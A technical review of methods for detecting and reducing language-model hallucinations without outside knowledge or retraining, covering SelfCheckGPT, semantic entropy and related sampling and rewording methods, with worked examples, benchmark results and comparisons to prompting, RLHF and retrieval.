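# Reducing hallucination without outside knowledge or retraining, compared with prompting, fine-tuning, RLHF and retrieval

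## What each kind of method needs

A large language model writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. It learned what is likely from a very large body of text, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the resulting sentence is true. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. To try to reduce hallucinations, some developers reword the question, some retrain the model, some give it documents to answer from, and some only compare what it writes on repeated attempts. These methods have different requirements, which limit who can use them and for which questions. A customer who reaches a model through a website cannot retrain it, and many questions aren't covered by a well-organized database.

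Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and requested an answer only "if you know". Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. According to the paper, such errors are likely because no pattern in language predicts a birthday, so a model has to have memorised it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the analysis implies that a model with no further training will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

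A sampling method would ask the model the same question again and treat the three conflicting dates as a warning. Prompting would change the wording, for instance by adding that no date is better than a wrong one. The question already included a prompt of this kind, "if you know", and it failed. Training would use many other questions to change the model so that it more often replies "I don't know" to one like this. Retrieval would search for a page about Kalai and place it before the question. If the model never stored the date, the right answer can come only from the page or from a different model that did store it, and the other methods can at best hold back a wrong answer.

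### Kinds of hallucination

Some wrong answers change from one attempt to the next. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call these confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary because they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws. For example, when a model is asked for the target of the drug sotorasib under identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The three different birthdays given for Kalai are also confabulations, and repeating the question is enough to expose them.

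Other wrong answers tend to recur in sample after sample, because the model absorbed a common misconception from its training text or has a systematic flaw in its reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish these errors from confabulations and state that their method does not help with them. They are the main difficulty for any method that relies only on the model's own answers, since agreement among samples looks the same whether the shared answer is true or false.

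A third group of errors involves a text that the user supplies. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a passage saying that plastic pollution harms marine life and disrupts ocean ecosystems. Asked what harms the passage describes, the model replies that plastic disrupts recycling in cities. That may well be true, but the passage does not support it. In other cases the answer contradicts the source. Checking for these errors requires only the document, unlike checking a person's birthday.

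How often a wrong answer persists depends on how much the question is varied. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took trivia and factual questions that two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had answered wrongly, and asked them again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings but no added information. With ten rewordings, 62% of the errors were recoverable, meaning that at least one version drew out the right answer. Another 36% persisted through every version without any expression of doubt. Kim, Gal and colleagues built the question set for this purpose, so these shares are a poor guide to ordinary use. Methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the recoverable errors they detected, but only 3.9% of the persistent ones they detected.

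Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for the persistent errors, almost the reverse of Farquhar's usage, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* still followed in April 2026. The two definitions can overlap. If no rewording ever produced the autumn date, the model's answers about Kalai's birthday would be confabulations under both, since they vary and none is right. Variation between samples is a sign that the model has no settled answer, but it isn't evidence that the model can produce the right one.

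Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Of the 91 hallucination papers that Kim and colleagues audited, 35% define it as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as a departure from a supplied text and 4% as an inconsistency within one response. All but one of the 24 first authors they surveyed thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four reported having done so. The distinction affects how to interpret a detection score, because part of a detector's score can come from answers where the reader already had a warning. The uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average suspicion, 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, to questions on which the model expressed doubt under some wording, compared with 0.54 for persistent errors and 0.43 for recoverable ones.

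### Zero-resource and black-box

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), whose method compares an answer with repeated samples, introduced the terms "zero-resource" and "black-box" to this subject together. A zero-resource method uses no outside source of facts, such as a database or a web search, when checking or correcting an answer. A black-box method needs only the text the model returns. A grey-box method also needs the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens (words or pieces of words), and a white-box method needs the model's weights or internal states. According to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), commercial services commonly expose token probabilities, but white-box methods are usually practical only for someone who runs the model locally.

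A method can meet either condition without the other. A detector that reads a model's internal states but consults no database is only zero-resource, while a program that looks up each claim in a chatbot's answer on the web is only black-box. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of detection methods, finds that some black-box methods rely on disagreement between answers and others on retrieved evidence. It adds that being able to work with any closed model may require repeated generation, retrieval or calls to a judging model. Different versions of the same idea can also fall into different categories. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that sorts detectors by the information they require, lists semantic entropy, a measure of how widely sampled answers differ in meaning, as grey-box, but Farquhar and colleagues also built a version that counts answers and needs only text.

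| Family | Outside facts | Model access | Training | Labelled data | Extra calls per question | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | Text | No | None | None, or a few if the model reviews its answer | No |
| Sampling and comparing | No | Text; token probabilities in some versions | No | None for the score, some to choose a cut-off | Often 10 to 20 | Sometimes one, to judge whether answers agree |
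| Checking against other models | No database | Text | No | Some, to choose a cut-off | Several | At least one |
| Preference tuning (RLHF, DPO) | Not when answering | Weights | Yes | Judgements of which answer is better | None | A reward model for RLHF, not for DPO |
| Training for abstention | Not when answering | Weights | Yes | Usually questions with known answers | None | Sometimes a grader |
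| Retrieval | Yes | Text | Optional | None in the simplest form | A search and a longer prompt | Often a model that ranks passages |

Most prompting has the same requirements as sampling for outside facts, model access and training. Telling a model to admit ignorance requires no database and works on any chatbot, so it is already zero-resource and black-box. Sampling adds more calls and a comparison outside the model, but the difference is one of degree, since a prompt that has the model draft, check and revise its answer also uses extra calls. A fair test of a sampling method would compare it with a good prompt that uses a similar amount of compute.

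Checking against other models is also hard to classify as working without outside knowledge. A second model consults no database, but it may have stored facts from its training text that the first model lacks. In practice, it is a limited and unreliable source of facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, with no web search, they got three different titles and three different years, all wrong. The disagreement was a useful sign of error, but in this case none of the answers could be used to correct it.

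### Sampling, voting, training and retrieval

At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then draws one. Temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the draw. At temperature *T*, each probability *p* becomes proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, they have about 78%, 20% and 2% at 0.5. At 0, by convention, the model always takes the top one. Manakul and colleagues generated the answer they wanted to check at temperature 0 and drew 20 comparison samples at temperature 1. They expected the samples to be informative because a model trained on a lot of text about Messi puts most of its probability on "footballer" after "Lionel Messi is a", while after "John Smith is a" the probability spreads over many professions, so repeated draws differ. Current systems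 still vary between draws. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model reached 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time.

In majority voting, or self-consistency, the system asks the same question several times, groups the replies that give the same answer, and returns the answer with the largest group. That group's share of the replies, such as 70% if seven of ten agree, often serves as a confidence score, and the system can abstain when it is too low. In their survey *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) consider comparing samples most effective for step-by-step tasks such as mathematical word problems. Voting amplifies whichever answer is most common, whether or not it is right. Suppose a question has two plausible answers. If each sample is right 60% of the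 time, a vote of five is right 68% of the time and a vote of 21 about 83%. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 32% and about 17% of the time. For the recoverable errors in Kim and colleagues' study, the right answer was seldom common. On the median question, it appeared in 17% of rewordings for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so a vote over those rewordings would find it only where the wrong answers scattered widely.

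In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model's weights so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. According to Kalai and colleagues, earlier work has shown that both techniques reduce hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A model may well repeat such errors in every sample, so training can reduce errors that sampling cannot. However, the result depends on the raters' judgements. A rater who can't check an obscure birthday may prefer a precise date to an admission of ignorance. Lamba and colleagues list human bias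 and the expense of collecting feedback as RLHF's limits.

Retrieval augmentation (RAG) adds text to the prompt without changing the model's weights. It needs a collection of documents, usually split into short passages, or access to a search engine. When a question arrives, a search program ranks the passages by how well they match it, and the system copies the best few into the prompt. In Kim and colleagues' tests, methods that supplied external knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors, and no other group of methods corrected them at a rate well above zero. With retrieval, the model can also give an answer that contradicts the document in its prompt.

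### Measuring errors and lost answers

This invented example illustrates the usual measures. A model answers ten questions, six of them correctly. A checker then draws 20 more samples for each question and records the share that agree with the original answer.

| Agreement | 100% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 35% | 30% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

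Suppose the checker flags every answer with agreement below 70%. It flags five, and three of those are wrong. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here three out of five, or 60%. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the checker flags, here three out of four, or 75%. Moving the cut-off changes both figures, usually in opposite directions, so researchers often report AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. In 19 of them the wrong answer has the lower agreement, so the AUROC is 0.79. For comparison, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested whether a model's hedging, meaning phrases that signal doubt, separates wrong answers from right ones. It found an AUROC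 of 0.56, and 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. The five answers above the cut-off have an average agreement of 90%, but only 80% of them are right, so the score is somewhat overconfident there. The five below average 39%, close to the 40% that are right. A good AUROC does not guarantee good calibration. Halving every percentage in the table would not change the ranking, and so would not change the AUROC, but the percentages would no longer match the share of answers that are right.

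If the system abstains on all five flagged questions, its coverage (the share of questions it answers) falls from 100% to 50%. Wrong answers fall from four to one, but the system also loses two correct answers. Accuracy on the questions it still answers rises from 60% to 80%. The remaining wrong answer is the confident one, with 90% agreement. A system that decided whether to abstain by tossing a coin would, on average, also answer half the questions and cut the errors from four to two, even though it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered would stay at 60%. A drop in errors therefore means little unless we know how many questions went unanswered.

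OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a company article about the Kalai paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. Much of the drop in wrong answers, but not all of it, comes from answering fewer questions. If o4-mini had abstained at random until it also answered only 48% of the questions, it would have been right on about 12% and wrong on about 36%. The newer model got nearly as many questions right as o4-mini actually did, and it was right on 46% of those it attempted, against 24% for o4-mini.

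Published hallucination rates can obscure this trade-off. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual knowledge from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that are wrong, partial or declined. A system that refused every question would therefore score 0%, the best possible rate. In late 2026 the lowest rates were 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of the questions correctly but was not among those three. The benchmark also has a net score, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and counts refusals as zero. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that score, with 67 out of 100.

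## SelfCheckGPT: comparing an answer with repeated samples

When Manakul and colleagues published SelfCheckGPT in 2023, the usual ways to check a model's answer required either a database of facts or token probabilities, which ChatGPT's users might not have. They presented SelfCheckGPT as the first zero-resource hallucination detector for black-box models. It assumes that a model's repeated answers will agree more on facts the model has learned than on claims it invents.

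### Scoring a sentence

SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the main answer with each of 20 samples drawn at temperature 1. Each sentence gets a score close to 0 if the samples support it and close to 1 if they don't. A passage's score is the average of its sentence scores.

Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison. In the most accurate, the prompt variant, a language model receives one sample and one sentence and answers yes or no to whether the sample supports the sentence. A "no" counts as 1, a "yes" as 0 and any other reply as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average of these values:

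*S* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₂₀) / 20

Suppose a generated biography says that a politician was born in Leeds. If five samples support this and 15 do not, the score is 15/20, or 0.75. A system with a cut-off of 0.5 would flag the sentence.

The second-best variant replaces the language model with a much smaller classifier for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier produces a raw number for each of the three outcomes. SelfCheckGPT ignores the neutral one and turns the numbers for support (*s*) and contradiction (*c*) into a probability of contradiction:

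*P* = exp(*c*) / (exp(*s*) + exp(*c*))

With *c* = 2 and *s* = 0, for example, *P* is about 0.88. The sentence's score is the average of *P* over the 20 samples. If *P* were 0.9 for 15 samples and 0.1 for the other five, the Leeds sentence would score 0.70.

Some of those 15 samples may leave out the birthplace rather than name another town. The prompt variant still counts them as failing to support the sentence, so a true detail that the model seldom mentions can get a high score. *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out this problem in methods that compare long texts fact by fact. It also gives an example of an error that such methods can miss: "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for proposing the theory of relativity." Einstein did propose the theory and did win the prize, but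 he didn't win it for relativity.

The passages in the original experiment averaged eight sentences, so checking one with the prompt variant took 20 model calls for the samples and about 160 for the comparisons. With four samples, or about 36 calls, the correlation between passage scores and human ratings was 76.47 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), nearly as high as the 78.32 with 20 samples. In both cases, GPT-3 wrote the text and ChatGPT made the comparisons. When GPT-3 also made the comparisons, with four samples, the correlation was 73.11. Less capable models could not make the comparisons reliably. Manakul and colleagues suggest that the NLI variant may be the most practical, since it scores almost as well and needs much less computation.

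### The test on GPT-3 biographies

No standard data set for this task existed, so Manakul and colleagues made one. They chose 238 subjects, mostly people, from a collection of Wikipedia biographies, sampling only from the fifth with the longest opening paragraphs to avoid very obscure subjects. GPT-3 wrote a Wikipedia-style passage about each, and annotators labelled 39.9% of the resulting 1,908 sentences as entirely invented, 33.1% as partly wrong and 27.0% as accurate. For 201 of the sentences, two annotators both labelled each one, with substantial agreement on whether it was accurate and moderate agreement on the three-way label.

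The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Because 72.96% of the sentences are inaccurate, a checker that flags sentences at random has about that precision no matter how many it flags. It therefore scores 72.96 out of 100 on this measure, while it would score 50 on AUROC.

The prompt variant scored 93.42, about three-quarters of the way from guessing to a perfect score. A simple rule that rates each sentence by its least likely token, using GPT-3's own probabilities, scored 87.51, a little over halfway, and needs no extra samples. Another model's probabilities were a poor substitute for customers who can't see GPT-3's. With probabilities from the open model LLaMA-30B, the correlation with human ratings was at most 35.57.

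The differences are larger on a harder task, which leaves out the 32 passages that were invented from start to finish. The checker must find the entirely invented sentences in the rest, and guessing scores only 29.72. The table gives results for the prompt variant and for the best of four scores based on GPT-3's probabilities, chosen separately for each row. The last column gives results with a Wikipedia paragraph in place of the samples.

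| Task | Guessing | GPT-3's probabilities | 20 samples | Wikipedia paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding inaccurate sentences | 72.96 | 87.51 | 93.42 | 93.59 |
| Finding invented sentences (harder task) | 29.72 | 38.89 | 53.19 | 65.26 |
| Finding accurate sentences | 27.04 | 53.97 | 67.09 | 73.11 |
| Correlation with human ratings of passages | – | 57.83 | 78.32 | 85.90 |

### Replacing the samples with a Wikipedia paragraph

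For the last column, Manakul and colleagues kept the same prompt but compared each sentence with the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the samples. This made almost no difference on the easiest task, where most of the sentences were wrong and many passages were entirely invented. On the harder task, the score rose from 53.19 with the samples to 65.26 with Wikipedia. The samples' improvement over guessing was about two-thirds of Wikipedia's. The passages in this task mix true and invented statements, so the model probably knew something about the person. Some of its false details may have recurred in the samples, and only an outside source could expose those.

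Checking an average passage against one source paragraph also takes fewer calls, about eight compared with about 180 against the samples. In this experiment, checking without a source was therefore less accurate and took more computing time.

The comparison favours Wikipedia in that every subject had a long opening paragraph and the checker was given the right one without searching. A real system may retrieve the wrong page or find none. But a single paragraph omits many true details, so a fuller source might have done better. The benefit also depended on how the system compared the texts. Using Wikipedia raised the NLI variant's correlation from 74.14 to 78.84, but lowered the correlation of a variant that looks for rare words from 64.71 to 28.67, because one paragraph contains too few words for it to count.

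### Acting on a flag

SelfCheckGPT scores text but does not change it. For fewer hallucinations to reach readers, a person or another program has to delete, revise or withhold what it flags, and the experiment did not test any of these steps.

A developer could delete the sentences with the highest scores and keep the rest. The method scores 67.09 at finding accurate sentences, so about two-thirds of the remaining sentences would be accurate, averaged over recall levels. This is much better than the original 27%, but a reader still could not rely on the text. Deletion also removes true information, because a third of the sentences were only partly wrong.

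Revising the answer requires a correct replacement, and the samples can't supply one if they name ten different towns instead of Leeds. Withholding the whole answer avoids this problem but loses everything that was right. Withholding makes more sense for short answers, where semantic entropy is often used to decide when to abstain, than for an eight-sentence biography.

### Reconstructing the question

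Repeating a question does not expose a mistake that the model makes every time. *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) reports many cases in which SelfCheckGPT accepted a false answer because the samples repeated the error. Its own method works backwards from the answer. Suppose the question is which actors played in the 1995 film *Jumanji*. Once the model has answered, the system shows it a few examples of answers followed by their questions, then the list of actors, and has it generate the question. If the list belongs to a different film, the generated question will probably be about that film.

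The system repeats this step five times, raising the temperature each time. An embedding model converts the original question and each reconstructed one into lists of numbers, which the system compares to measure how similar the questions are in meaning. If the average similarity is below 0.91, the system flags the answer. Yehuda and colleagues set this cut-off using a separate collection of similar and dissimilar questions.

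Yehuda and colleagues tested the method on questions about film casts, books and capital cities. Their main result is for Llama-2 7B, a small open model that got 87% of the film casts wrong. The method identified the model's errors with a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 63% for SelfCheckGPT. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers passed, so guessing gives 50%.

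Much of this advantage comes from the choice of cut-off and from extra models. On AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off, the scores were closer, at 0.87 against 0.82 for SelfCheckGPT. The 0.87 was achieved with three models reconstructing the questions. With Llama-2 7B alone, the AUROC was about the same as SelfCheckGPT's, at 0.82. When each of the three tested models reconstructed its own questions about films and books, the results ranged from 0.02 worse than SelfCheckGPT to 0.04 better.

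Working backwards from an answer to its question can also fail. A cast list with one false name still points to the right film, so the check misses the error. A true answer that fits many questions can lead back to the wrong one. In some cases, the same model gave a false answer and then recovered the original question from it, making the same false link in both directions.

### Rewording the question or the answer

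Other methods reword the question and check whether the answer changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, asked GPT-3.5 whether 3691 is a prime number. It repeatedly said no and gave false divisors such as 7 and 13. When they reworded the question as "Is the number 3691 prime?", it correctly said yes. SAC3 has the model write ten rewordings of a question, discards any that change the meaning, and collects an answer to each of the rest. The score is the share of these answers that disagree with the original one.

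On 500 questions about prime numbers, rewording the question instead of repeating it raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.99. This was an unusually easy test, because the right answer was always yes and the researchers had written the false answers themselves. On two sets of general questions, with errors that GPT-3.5 had made, AUROC rose by about 0.07, to 0.81 and 0.77. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) later compared the question-rewording version of SAC3, using five samples, with SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant, using 20, on two small open models and three question sets. SelfCheckGPT scored higher in five of the six combinations.

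Correct answers can also change when the wording does. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) removed random sampling and varied only the wording. The answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, and up to 47% of the sets of rewordings produced conflicting answers. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) changed the format of multiple-choice questions, for instance by shuffling the options. On a medical test, models changed their answers to more than half of the questions, although their overall accuracy barely changed. A detector based on rewording will therefore flag some right answers as well as wrong ones.

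*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) presents MetaQA, which rewords the answer instead of resampling it. MetaQA has the model write several paraphrases and negations of its answer, then asks it separately whether each is true. If the answer is right, the model should accept the paraphrases and reject the negations. In one example, SelfCheckGPT gave a false answer to a legal question a hallucination score of only 0.1, because the samples mostly repeated it, while MetaQA gave it 1.0. Across three question sets, MetaQA caught 50% of GPT-4o's hallucinations and SelfCheckGPT caught 31%. MetaQA's precision was also slightly higher.

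The comparison may have been unfair to SelfCheckGPT, which depends on variation between samples. Yang and colleagues report setting the temperature of all models to 0.1, and at that temperature the samples would hardly vary. For example, a token with a 60% probability at temperature 1, ahead of alternatives at 30% and 10%, would be chosen 99.9% of the time.

Another approach needs only one extra answer instead of several. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, made GPT-3 begin its second answer with "I am not sure but it could be" and used an NLI model to compare it with the first. On one set of questions, this gave an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.68 for SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant with eight samples. On another set, both methods scored 0.73. In a smaller analysis of the same two question sets, GPT-3 repeated 43% to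 45% of its wrong answers despite the changed wording. Joo and colleagues tested only GPT-3, so newer models may respond differently to the phrase.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

SelfCheckGPT remains a common baseline, and its prompt variant still performs fairly well. Gupta and colleagues compared it with their own method, ConFactCheck, which asks a separate question about each key fact in an answer. Across four data sets and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, SelfCheckGPT had the larger area under the precision-recall curve in four of the eight combinations, ConFactCheck did in three, and they tied in one. On the original GPT-3 biographies, SelfCheckGPT was ahead with both models, scoring 0.92 and 0.90 against ConFactCheck's 0.86 and 0.85. ConFactCheck was faster, at about 9.5 seconds per question with Llama against 13.4, but it needs token probabilities, so it is not fully black-box.

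The NLI variant did less well in *OpenHalDet*, which tested it with five samples per question on 17 data sets. Averaged over the question-answering sets, its AUROC was 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.63 for the newer Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. A score based on the token probabilities of a single answer did better on all four models tested, by 0.01 to 0.04. The best detectors that read internal states reached 0.78 to 0.82, although most of them needed labelled examples for training. On science problems that require a theorem, the NLI variant scored between 0.50 and 0.56, little better than guessing. The benchmark did not include the stronger prompt variant, and more samples might have helped.

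The main practical objection to SelfCheckGPT is still the amount of computation it needs. *KG-Guard* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from a structured database, adapted SelfCheckGPT as a baseline and found that it needed the most computation of the methods compared, because the whole answering system has to run again for every sample.

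## Semantic entropy: declining to answer when samples differ in meaning

For short answers, a system can use semantic entropy to decide whether to answer or abstain. It samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If the spread exceeds a chosen threshold, the system abstains. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024.

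### Grouping the answers

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy over exact wording can overstate a model's uncertainty. A model that alternates between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" looks uncertain by this measure, although both sentences give the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with three answers whose probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the entropy over wording is still 0.94, but the first two answers mean the same thing, so the entropy over meanings is only 0.33.

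Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The system attaches the question to each answer before checking, because an answer like "Paris" is not a statement on its own. Kuhn and colleagues used a small NLI model for the check and tested it on 300 answers. Its decisions matched their own labels 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about supplied passages. Each new answer only has to be compared with one member of each existing group, so grouping takes little compute compared with sampling.

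The check can be too strict. When Llama 2 70B was asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, some sampled answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The exact date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into two groups and the method flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

### Computing the entropy

If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the probability, the semantic entropy is

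*SE* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Suppose ten samples fall into groups of seven, two and one by meaning. Their shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which give terms of 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 and a total of 0.80 nats. The total would be 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, if every sample had a different meaning, and 0 if they all had the same meaning, whether they were right or wrong.

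This calculation uses the discrete version of the method, which takes the shares from counts and so needs only text. Farquhar and colleagues used it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time. Their standard version is grey-box. It weights each sample by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers don't count for less because of their length. It then adds up the weights in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Suppose the ten samples all have different wording, and the weights are 0.8 for each of the seven, 0.5 for each of the two and 0.4 for the last one. The group totals are 5.6, 1.0 and 0.4, the shares are 80%, 14% and 6%, and the entropy is 0.62 instead of 0.80. In the *Nature* experiments the two versions performed about equally well, so a customer who sees only text can use the discrete version with little loss in performance.

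The 2023 paper instead estimated the entropy by averaging the logarithms over the groups. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that this is a mistake, because it gives every group the same weight, even unlikely ones. For the second Paris example, with groups of 90% and 10%, it would give 1.20 instead of 0.33. The *Nature* version corrects this.

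Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also object that entropy describes the whole set of samples, not the answer the system is about to give. In the example with groups of seven, two and one, the entropy is 0.80 even if the system returns the answer that only one sample supports. Lower entropy also doesn't always mean a larger majority. A split of six and four has a smaller majority than seven, two and one, but a lower entropy, at 0.67.

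Semantic entropy isn't clearly better than self-consistency. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting which mathematics problems the small model Qwen3 4B could solve. With five answers per problem, self-consistency scored 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a version of the model trained to judge its own ability scored 0.80.

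### The experiments in *Nature*

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from 2023: Llama 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two, and Mistral Instruct 7B. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and elementary mathematics. Some sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers left the passages out because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. For each question, the model gave one answer at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 marked against a reference answer. It then gave ten more at temperature 1, which the researchers used to calculate the entropy.

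Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. The average was 0.70 for showing the model its sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true, and 0.69 for both entropy over wording and a classifier trained on the model's internal states. The classifier did worse on questions from a set it had not seen in training. Semantic entropy needs no training, and its AUROC varied little between models, from 0.78 to 0.81.

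These figures count every wrong answer, including those a model repeats consistently. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard them as a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. The count of all errors is more relevant to someone who wants fewer false statements of any kind.

To measure the benefit of abstaining, the researchers ranked the questions by entropy, had the system decline more and more of them, and calculated its accuracy on the rest. Semantic entropy had the largest area under the resulting curve on average. But a developer has to pick one point on the curve, and the area doesn't show how many correct answers the system withholds at that point.

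A separate experiment applied the discrete version to 21 short biographies by GPT-4. A language model split them into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false, and wrote six questions for each claim. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the claim's score was the average entropy over the six questions. This takes 18 answers per claim, or about 130 for a typical biography. The method separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. It also gave the highest accuracy when the system rejected up to a fifth of the claims. At higher rejection rates, showing GPT-4 the alternative answers and then asking about the original was slightly better.

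Results on newer models vary more. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four small models on trivia questions and found AUROCs from 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen3 4B had an AUROC of 0.84, but many questions had an entropy of almost exactly zero, and no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones among these. A classifier trained on Qwen's internal states gave these answers different scores and reached an AUROC of 0.89. Combining the two scores generally improved the results, but the classifier needs labelled answers and access to the model's internals, which semantic entropy was meant to avoid. Instruction tuning can also lower semantic entropy's AUROC, so a good result on one model doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

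### Choosing the threshold

Whether a system should answer at an entropy of 0.80 depends on how often the model is wrong at that level on that kind of question. A developer can find this out only by testing the model on questions with known answers, so choosing a threshold for a target error rate requires labelled data, even though computing semantic entropy does not.

One way to set the threshold is to choose the highest value at which, say, 5% of the answers given to a set of labelled questions are wrong. The error rate on new questions may be higher by chance. When Phillips and colleagues did this for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the actual error rate stayed well above the strict targets. None of the entropy-based scores reduced it to 15% unless the model declined nearly every question.

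Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, add a safety margin. For each possible threshold, their method counts the *n* labelled questions that the system would answer and the share *r* of those answers that are wrong. It then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. The simpler of their two bounds is

*B* = *r* + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

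where *δ* is the accepted chance that the true rate is higher than *B*. The method picks the highest threshold at which *B* is within the target, and if there is none, it reports that the target is unattainable.

Suppose the system would answer 400 of the labelled questions and get 12 wrong, an error rate of 3%. With *δ* at 5%, the margin is 6.1 percentage points and the bound is 9.1%, too high for a 5% target. The other bound, Clopper–Pearson, uses the exact binomial distribution and gives about 4.8%, just low enough. Even with no errors, a 5% target would require at least 59 labelled answers with the exact bound and 600 with the simpler one.

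Dong and Shinnou tested the method on trivia questions with seven open models, using semantic entropy from ten samples. They randomly split the questions in half 100 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other for testing. The table gives the results for a 5% target with the exact bound. The second and third columns of figures cover only the splits in which the method found a threshold.

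| Model | Wrong when answering everything | Wrong among answers given | Questions answered | Splits with no valid threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 0 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.8% | 3.9% | 67.0% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62.1% | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.6% | 3.7% | 56.7% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 3.7% | 39.0% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 3.8% | 23.8% | 34 |
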